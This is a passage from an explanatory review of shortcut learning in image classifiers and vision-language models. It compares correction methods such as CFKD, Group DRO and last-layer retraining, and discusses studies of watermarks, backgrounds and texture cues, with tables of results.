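The fifth method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), adds edited images to the training set. A generator edits each training image until the network's prediction changes, and a teacher judges whether the correct label has changed too. If an edit only makes a watermark bolder but the network now predicts a smile, the teacher rejects the new label. The edited face then joins the training set with its original label, adding to the rare examples of unsmiling faces with bold watermarks. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) also used a teacher that accepts or rejects edits at random, to check that any improvement comes from the judgements and not just from the extra images.

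The table gives accuracies averaged over the four groups for five of the nine versions tested. Each class had its own usual value of the cue in the balanced versions, but only one class did in the one-sided versions.

| Task and shortcut | Uncorrected | Last layer | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background brightness (balanced) | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
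| Smiling; watermark (balanced) | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair; gender (one-sided) | 76.2% | 76.9% | 77.2% | 77.1% | 78.6% | 87.2% |
| Cancer in tissue; colour due to the hospital (one-sided) | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 81.5% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles; their size (original data) | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

CFKD had the highest average on six of the nine versions and the second highest on two. On the one-sided cancer data, it brought no gain, and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender looked at the edited tissue images but could not determine why.

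The comparison favours CFKD because its teacher, standing in for a human expert, was a network trained on data without the shortcut, and the other methods had no such help. The results therefore show what CFKD can do with a reliable teacher, which may be hard to find for tissue images. Bender also helped to develop CFKD.

Last-layer retraining was at a particular disadvantage. Its inventors recommend using images that the network hasn't seen, but Delzer and Bender reused training images so that every method had the same data, usually eight images from each of four groups. The network usually classified all 32 correctly already, so the loss was close to zero and the last layer barely changed. The follicle data allowed 93 images per group. The network had classified only 81.6% of these correctly, and the method came second.

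Scarce data also made it difficult to choose settings. With two validation images in a rare group, one image changes that group's accuracy by 50 percentage points and the average over four groups by 12.5. A setting can therefore be chosen because of one lucky prediction. On the follicle data, the chosen version of P-ClArC scored 76.6% on the test set, while another with a different concept vector would have reached 81.1%. RR-ClArC has more settings and was very sensitive to them. The figures are therefore a rough guide to these methods under severe scarcity, and offer little evidence of how they would rank with hundreds of exceptions.

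### Retraining on broken rules

Another correction method, published in October 2026, includes the probes that Dankworth and colleagues used to detect circles in digit networks. It uses rules such as "a circle implies 0, 6, 8 or 9". A program looks for a small change to an image's pixels that makes the network break a rule, for example by detecting a circle while answering 7. The network then trains on equal numbers of original and altered images.

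The program needs degrees of truth to search by gradient. If the probe gives "circle" a value of 0.9 and the highest value among the four permitted digits is 0.2, the rule has a truth value of 0.2. The program then changes the pixels to lower that value. An ordinary adversarial attack changes them only to make the final label wrong.

The researchers tested whether this removes shortcuts on German traffic signs. They gave each class of sign a 5-by-5-pixel square in its own colour, at a fixed place on the left of the image. As a control, they trained one set of networks on images altered to fit the rules more closely. The table gives F1 scores on the original data, averaged over five runs.

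| Network | No retraining | Ordinary adversarial images | Rules broken | Rules strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.522 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.964 |
| M3 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.296 | 0.861 | 0.881 | 0.862 |
| Vision transformer | 0.132 | 0.926 | 0.939 | 0.925 |
| VGG-16 | 0.689 | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.991 |

LeNet improved from 0.522 to 0.965, but the gain can't be credited to the rules, because ordinary adversarial images produced the same score and strengthening the rules did almost as well. M3 had nothing to correct. For the other three networks, breaking the rules gave the highest scores, 0.005 to 0.020 above ordinary adversarial retraining. ResNet-8's scores varied by about 0.04 to 0.05 between runs, so its advantage of 0.020 could be chance.

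The common factor may be the altered pixels. Each attack could change a pixel's brightness by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which may be enough to make the rectangle's colour unreliable for predicting the class. The comparison lacks a network retrained only on unaltered images, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the attacks. On MNIST, some runs of VGG-16 failed to converge with the rules, and its average score fell from 0.992 to 0.913.

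### Information needed in advance

The methods differ in what somebody has to supply before the correction can start.

| Method | Information needed |
|---|---|
| Randomising a cue | Which cue to change, and how to change it without changing the label |
| Foreground-only images, attribution penalties | The outline of the object or of the irrelevant area |
| Group DRO | The value of the cue for every training and validation image |
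| Last-layer retraining | The value of the cue for enough images to form equal groups |
| P-ClArC and RR-ClArC | Examples with and without the cue in the same class |
| CFKD | A teacher without the shortcut, and a generator of realistic edits |
| Concept rules | Correct rules, and labelled examples of each concept |

Most of these methods assume that someone has already found the shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues call finding it the more challenging task and note that earlier successes with explanations often involved cues the researchers knew about. Averaging several networks, as Hidayat did, doesn't require knowing the cue, but each network may still rely on it. Correcting for one known cue can also let a network rely more on another.

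Delzer and Bender tried to find the groups automatically by clustering attribution maps, as Lapuschkin and colleagues had done. This gave usable labels for only five of the nine versions, and a person usually had to draw the clusters by hand because automatic clustering rarely worked. For the balanced smiling task, only 20% of the images assigned to one rare group had the unusual watermark. RR-ClArC's average accuracy on that task fell from 68.7% with the true labels to 57.0% with the cluster labels. On other images, the clusters followed an accidental black bar or the colour behind a face instead of the intended shortcut.

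An outline may also be wrong, which is why *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) includes masks that cover only half of a decoy square and others that mark an irrelevant area. Even a perfect outline helps little on the original Fashion-MNIST, where the background is already blank. A foreground-only image with a black background would be almost identical to the original, so any reliance on the margins would remain. Randomly shifting and resizing the garments would work better.

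An attribution penalty could even hurt performance on those images. The gap between trouser legs lies outside the garment, so Invariance would discourage a network from using it, even though the gap can distinguish trousers from a dress. For digits, an outline can't separate a closed loop from the rest of the stroke. Training a network not to rely too much on loops would require edited digits, such as nines with a small gap in the loop that people still read as nines.

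### Accuracy on in-distribution tests

Removing a shortcut often lowers the score on test images that still contain it. If a coloured square matches the class 95% of the time, a network that uses only the square scores 95% on the in-distribution test and 10% on the shifted one, while a network that recognises 85% of the garments by shape alone scores 85% on both. Choosing between them by the in-distribution test would select the network that uses the square. Dembinsky and colleagues found that when scores on the shifted test improved, in-distribution scores often stayed the same or fell, especially with strong cues. The combined version had some of the largest drops.

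Improving a network on the rare groups can also make it worse on the common ones. On the balanced squares, Group DRO raised accuracy in the worst group from 1.8% to 50.3%, but Delzer and Bender report that the network became less confident about the common groups and misclassified some images it had previously classified correctly. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC avoided this on the squares.

Training a classifier to stop using a shortcut doesn't have to make it worse on the original test distribution. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) compared ways of rebalancing the data and of separating the disease from the shortcut inside the network. All the methods improved the ranking of diseased over healthy cases by 1 to 3 points on the original test distribution, and the best improved it by about 10% on the distribution where the methods helped most. Only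 one of the methods that combined rebalancing with separation did better than rebalancing alone.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, report gains on both kinds of test without naming a shortcut in advance. Their program finds regions whose removal pushes the network towards a wrong class, fills them with blurred or averaged pixels, and trains the network on the altered images with their original labels. For one network, accuracy rose by 5.7 points on ImageNet and by 18.0 on a shifted version of it. The program covers whatever the network depends on most, which could be a shortcut such as a watermark or part of the object such as a swan's head. Higher accuracy may therefore come from learning more parts of the object, and doesn't by itself show that the network uses fewer shortcuts.

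## Shortcuts in larger image models

Exceptions in the training set weaken shortcuts in larger images, as they do in digits. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) tested this in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, using pictures of birds pasted onto land or water and a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. When half of the waterbirds in the training set were on land, the network recognised 84% of the waterbirds on land in the test set. When only 5% were on land, it recognised 46%, and when none were, 22%. Ordinary photographs have uncontrolled backgrounds and contain many cues at once, so it is harder to find out which cue a network relies on, and correcting for one may not be enough.

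### Texture and shape

In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues concluded from their cue-conflict images that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet classify images more by texture than by shape, while people do the opposite. The experiment may have exaggerated the difference. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* points out that the people answered by clicking on icons that showed each object's outline, which could have steered them towards shape. A network may also follow texture when the two conflict because the texture is more conspicuous, even if it relies mainly on shape in ordinary photographs.

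That 2025 study therefore weakened one cue at a time in 800 photographs from 16 categories. Cutting each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupted the overall shape. A 6 by 6 grid disrupted local shape too. A filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges weakened texture. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained. CLIP is a model trained to match images with captions.

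| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% |

The researchers conclude that convolutional networks rely mostly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance. But the comparison between shape and texture is uneven, because by the study's own measures the smoothing left about half of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Stronger smoothing might have hurt the networks' performance more. The results make it unlikely that the networks depend overwhelmingly on texture, but they don't show which cue matters more.

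Convolutional networks correctly classified 46% of the shape images and 63% of the texture images in the separate sets made by Kim and colleagues. The sets contain different classes, which could explain the gap, but the networks can clearly use both cues.

### Scenery that triggers a label

The standard example of reliance on scenery involves animals. In 2018, Beery, Van Horn and Perona reported that a classifier could miss a cow standing on a beach instead of the usual grass. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues cite this case in *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023) and look for the opposite error, in which a classifier assigns the label based on the scenery alone.

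They searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for shortcuts. For each class, they multiplied the last hidden layer's outputs by the class's weights and found the combinations of these products that varied most among its training images. They could then pick out the photographs in which a combination added most to the class's score. They also altered a plain grey image to increase that contribution. For one hummingbird combination, this produced an image of a bird feeder with no bird.

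One person inspected ten combinations per class, taking about 45 seconds per class, and a second person checked the findings. They agreed on 322 spurious features in 230 classes. To confirm some of these features, Neuhaus and colleagues collected real photographs that contained the cue without the object. Four networks labelled feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus as koalas. They even labelled bees on a feeder as hummingbirds, although ImageNet has a class for bees.

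Only some of these shortcuts cause errors in an ordinary test. Water jets appear in photographs of both fountains and fireboats, but more often with fireboats, so the networks mislabel many fountains. A feeder without a hummingbird may never appear in the test set, so relying on feeders may cause no errors there. The researchers searched nine million images for likely examples and kept those that all four networks got wrong, so their photographs show that a feeder can be enough to produce the label "hummingbird", but not how often this happens.

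### The carton watermark

Many of ImageNet's training photographs of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle, giving the name of a carton factory or a contact person. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Li, Evtimov and colleagues found that networks had learned to use the watermark as a cue for "carton". None of the carton photographs in the validation set has the watermark. A ResNet-50 recognised only 48% of them, compared with 76% of all images, so in this case ordinary errors hinted at the shortcut.

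The researchers then laid a transparent watermark over every validation image. ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points. Overall accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points across all the models tested.

The fall in overall accuracy reflects more than the carton shortcut. ResNet-50's average probability for "carton" rose by only 7.6 points, while its accuracy fell by 26.7 points. The watermark also covers part of each object, which can cause other mistakes. The improvement on cartons is better evidence of the shortcut, because covering part of a carton should make it harder to recognise.

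### Correcting one shortcut can strengthen another

Li and colleagues made UrbanCars, an image dataset for studying two shortcuts together. A network has to tell city cars from country cars, and each car appears against a background with a second object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each match the type of car in 95% of the training images, independently of each other, so both are misleading in only 0.25% of them.

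An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 97.6% on images with the same mix of cues as its training images. The first row of the table shows how far its accuracy fell when the cues were misleading. The other rows show results for the same architecture trained with Group DRO, using labels for one or both cues.

| Training | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 points | 11.2 points | 69.2 points |
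| Group DRO, background labels | 4.2 points | 26.9 points | 56.5 points |
| Group DRO, object labels | 31.4 points | 0.5 points | 54.9 points |
| Group DRO, both labels | 10.9 points | 3.6 points | 16.4 points |

In the first row, two misleading cues together do far more damage than the sum of their separate effects. Adding up scores for each cue can produce this effect. Suppose the car's shape adds 1 to the score for the correct class, while the background and the object each add or subtract 0.7. The answer is still right with one misleading cue, because the total is 1 − 0.7 + 0.7 = 1, but wrong with two, because the total falls to 1 − 0.7 − 0.7 = −0.4.

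Correcting for the background alone more than doubled the drop in accuracy caused by a misleading object, and correcting for the object alone doubled the drop caused by a misleading background. The remaining cue still matched the label in 95% of the images, so the network could rely on it more and still classify most of them correctly. Each correction still reduced the drop on images where both cues were misleading.

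The network also learned the two cues at different times. After one pass through the training data, its predictions matched the background on 82.6% of the validation images and the object on 60.6%. After two passes, they matched each on about 71%. Some correction methods use a briefly trained network to estimate which images contain a shortcut, and the shortcuts they find depend on when that training stops. One of them, JTT, increased reliance on the object shortcut when it used the network trained for one pass, and on the background shortcut when it used the network trained for two.

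On ImageNet the side effects were smaller. The watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 30 percentage points before the last layer was retrained on images with altered textures, and by 36 points afterward. Each class has 50 validation images, so the difference is three images.

### Where shortcuts sit inside a network

If a few neurons were responsible for a shortcut, removing them would be an easy correction. Le and colleagues looked for such neurons with a score based on attribution maps. For each neuron, they used Grad-CAM to find the image region that the neuron responds to, and compared it with a mask of the spurious cue:

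score = average over images of (area of the region inside the mask / area of the region).

A neuron scores 1 if it responds only to the area of the cue, and 0 if it never responds to that area. One of their datasets contains skin lesions, some photographed next to a coloured calibration patch. In training, patches appeared with 47% of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. A ResNet-18 recognised 57% of the cancers without a patch but only 37% of those to which the researchers had added one.

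Scores for the neurons in its last hidden layer ranged from 0 to 0.8. Switching off those above 0.7 raised accuracy on cancers with a patch from 37% to only 40%. Retraining the last layer on balanced data raised accuracy to 71%, yet the average score of the neurons still in use fell only from 0.40 to 0.39. The retraining had combined the neurons differently without removing the ones that responded to the patch. A method that cut connections throughout the network reached 73% and lowered the average score to 0.18.

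The same neurons can also encode both features. When Le and colleagues cut the connections that seemed to encode the patch, accuracy on cancers with and without a patch became almost equal, but accuracy on those without one fell from 57% to 49%.

The score shares the weaknesses of the maps it is calculated from, which may highlight a patch just because it is conspicuous. A vision transformer's average score was 0.23, lower than the ResNet's, but it recognised only 16% of the cancers with a patch. Its maps were spread over more of the image, so the lower score doesn't mean it relied on the patch less.

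*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) measures errors instead of using maps. Tsoy and Konstantinov divided four kinds of network into six blocks each, from the first filters to the final layer. They trained the blocks in parallel, some on images with a shortcut and the rest on images without it, so that the blocks could adapt to one another. In one dataset, the shortcut was an MNIST digit blended into the corner of each CIFAR-10 photograph, and the digit matched the photograph's class almost every time.

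Let E be the error rate on images where the digit is uninformative. The contributions of the early blocks are

encoding = E(all blocks trained with the shortcut) − E(only the late blocks trained with it),

forgetting = E(only the early blocks trained with it) − E(no block trained with it).

Encoding measures how far the early blocks make the shortcut available to later ones, and forgetting measures how much useful information about the object the early blocks lose.

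For a ResNet-18, E rose from 4.3% without the shortcut to 25.3% with it. The first four blocks accounted for about 85% of this rise by encoding but only 5% by forgetting. These figures imply an error rate of about 7.5% if only the last two blocks learned from images with the shortcut, and 5.3% if only the first four did. The early blocks had picked up the digit but still passed on most of what the later blocks needed to recognise the object.

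When the shortcut was nearly perfect, the final layer accounted for 67% to 88% of the forgetting across the four networks and three datasets. Training only that layer on clean images would therefore undo most of the forgetting. This helps to explain why last-layer retraining can work, although Tsoy and Konstantinov trained the layer on a full set of clean images, which is rarely available in practice.

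No single block of the ResNet-18 accounted for the shortcut. When the researchers measured the six blocks separately, the blocks' encoding contributions added up to 144% because the blocks interact. Where the network encoded a shortcut also depended on the cue. It encoded the corner digit mostly in its fourth block, and gender, used as a cue for hair colour, mostly in its fifth. Removing a shortcut from one fixed place is therefore unlikely to work for every network and cue.

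### Images without objects

Most of these experiments use photographs of objects, where shape is the obvious intended feature. In other tasks, people want the network to use texture. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied images of tissue samples, fabrics and ground surfaces, among others. They split each image into components that vary slowly across it, such as shading, and components that vary quickly, such as the threads of a fabric.

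Networks trained on the complete images depended mostly on a few of the slowest components. The researchers then trained and tested new networks on images without these components, and accuracy rose by up to 10%. A ResNet-50 classifying tissue samples improved from 84% to 88%. The finer patterns were therefore more useful, but training had favoured the coarse ones, much as small networks favour an available cue over a more predictive one. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of object images, accuracy rose by only 0.6%.

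Şirin and colleagues also use "shortcut" for a cue that lowers accuracy even on an in-distribution test. Their test with artificial fog fits the usual meaning better. The fog, which mainly changes the slow components, reduced accuracy by up to 70%. Networks trained without those components recovered up to 40%.

Conclusions from object photographs can therefore mislead in other fields. For example, discouraging a fabric classifier from using texture could remove the feature it is meant to use. Image size also matters. When the researchers shrank pictures of ground surfaces from 224 to 56 pixels across, the slowest component's contribution to accuracy grew from 28% to 47%. However, the CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels across and showed a more balanced pattern, so networks for 28-pixel digits and garments may not depend even more on coarse cues.

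### Vision-language models

A vision-language model receives an image and a text and answers in words. Unlike an image classifier, it can take the shortcut of answering from the question alone. *MMGist* (2026) withheld the images from five models, including GPT-5-Mini, Claude-Haiku-4.5 and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, and they still answered 66.7% of the questions correctly on AI2D, a benchmark about science diagrams. Some of the questions can be answered from general knowledge, and others have only one plausible option. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model used the diagrams, though the test doesn't show that models ignore diagrams when they have them.

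Backgrounds also affect larger models. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to list things that often appear with an object, such as a road with a fire hydrant. An object detector then ranked photographs by how clearly they showed each cue, and the researchers asked the models whether the object was there. In COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes, GPT-4o-mini recognised objects in 88.0% of the photographs with the cue and 67.6% of those without it. In photographs without the object, the model reported seeing it 26 times as often when the cue was present.

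These figures overstate the effect of a typical cue because they come from the most influential cue for each object, chosen from up to 32 candidates. Objects in unusual places may also be smaller or partly hidden, and the 26-fold increase could be from a very low rate. But Hosseini and colleagues found significant effects in every model they tested, including Qwen-3.5-9B, a 2026 model added in a revision. In August 2026, *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* still described reliance on backgrounds as a problem when the object is absent or hard to see.

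In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) started instead from the 11,225 of 55,911 questions about images that GPT-4o got wrong. GPT-4o and then human reviewers selected errors that seemed to come from a spurious cue, such as answering that the weather is rainy because someone is holding an umbrella in sunshine. For each error, they generated ten images with the cue and ten without. They kept 124 cases in which the cue lowered accuracy by at least 30 points for one of three models.

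| Model | Original photographs | Generated images with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

Every original photograph was one that GPT-4o had got wrong, so the low scores don't show that shortcuts are common. The 124 cases are about 0.2% of the questions the researchers started with. The true share is probably higher, since the selection was strict and would have missed any shortcut that gave the right answer. The collection also includes ordinary confusions, such as mistaking a mannequin for a person.

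Warning GPT-4o about spurious cues raised its score on the original photographs from 16.1% to 41.9%, which is still about the level of guessing. Hosseini and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from such warnings. Further training worked better. It raised a small Qwen model's score from 35.2% to 78.4% on kinds of cue absent from its training examples, but its performance on ordinary questions fell by 14%. Yang and colleagues suggest that part of models' usual performance depends on shortcuts. The model may instead have learned to avoid the most obvious answer, which was always wrong in the new training examples but is usually right elsewhere.

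### How much scale and varied data help

The optimistic view is that the varied images used to train large models contain so many exceptions that shortcuts stop being useful. The carton watermark partly supports this view.

| Model | Training images | Fall in overall accuracy | Rise on cartons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 26.7 points | 40 points |
| Vision transformer, ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 6.2 points | 34 points |
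| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 400 million from the web | 4.9 points | 12 points |
| CLIP, ViT-H/14 | 2 billion from the web | 3.6 points | 16 points |

Switching from the ResNet to a large transformer trained on the same images reduced the overall damage by three quarters, but the watermark helped with cartons almost as much as before. CLIP's much larger training sets reduced that benefit too, but using five times as many images didn't reduce it further. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in the web collections as well. Adding more photographs from a source where watermarks and cartons also appear together doesn't supply the missing examples of one without the other.

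Larger training sets seem to help more if they give the cue a separate label. Neuhaus and colleagues measured how reliably models gave a higher class probability to real members of a class than to photographs with only the cue, where 1 is a perfect score. Training first on a larger version of ImageNet raised one vision transformer's score from 0.850 to 0.917. Bird feeders and eucalyptus are separate classes in that version, so the model was trained to distinguish them from hummingbirds and koalas. A larger CLIP model trained on two billion web images scored 0.912. Flagpoles and bookshops remained difficult after the extra training.

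Captions may work in a similar way. CLIP came closest to people in the test with shuffled and smoothed photographs, and *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that guidance from language makes image models rely more on shape. The paper's result comes from cue-conflict images, though, which can give unreliable estimates. Şirin and colleagues found that CLIP depended heavily on the slowest components of ground surfaces and lost accuracy sharply without them. DINOv3, a model trained on images alone, did better than DINOv2. It has ten times as many weights, but it was also trained differently, so size may not be the reason.

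Training on more data can reduce a model's reliance on one shortcut while increasing its reliance on another. Li and colleagues tested a transformer trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images. When they fitted only a new last layer for ImageNet, it classified drawings and other unusual renderings much better than the same design trained on ImageNet alone. However, its accuracy fell by 10.4 points when backgrounds no longer matched the objects, compared with 5.4 for the ImageNet version. Adjusting all the weights instead reduced the fall to 4.4 points.

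The evidence suggests that many shortcuts have diminished but not disappeared. It is less clear how much the newest vision-language models have improved, because most of the models in these tests date from 2024 or 2025 and have since been replaced. A fair comparison would test old and new models on the same photographs, with and without a cue, and select the photographs without looking at any model's mistakes.
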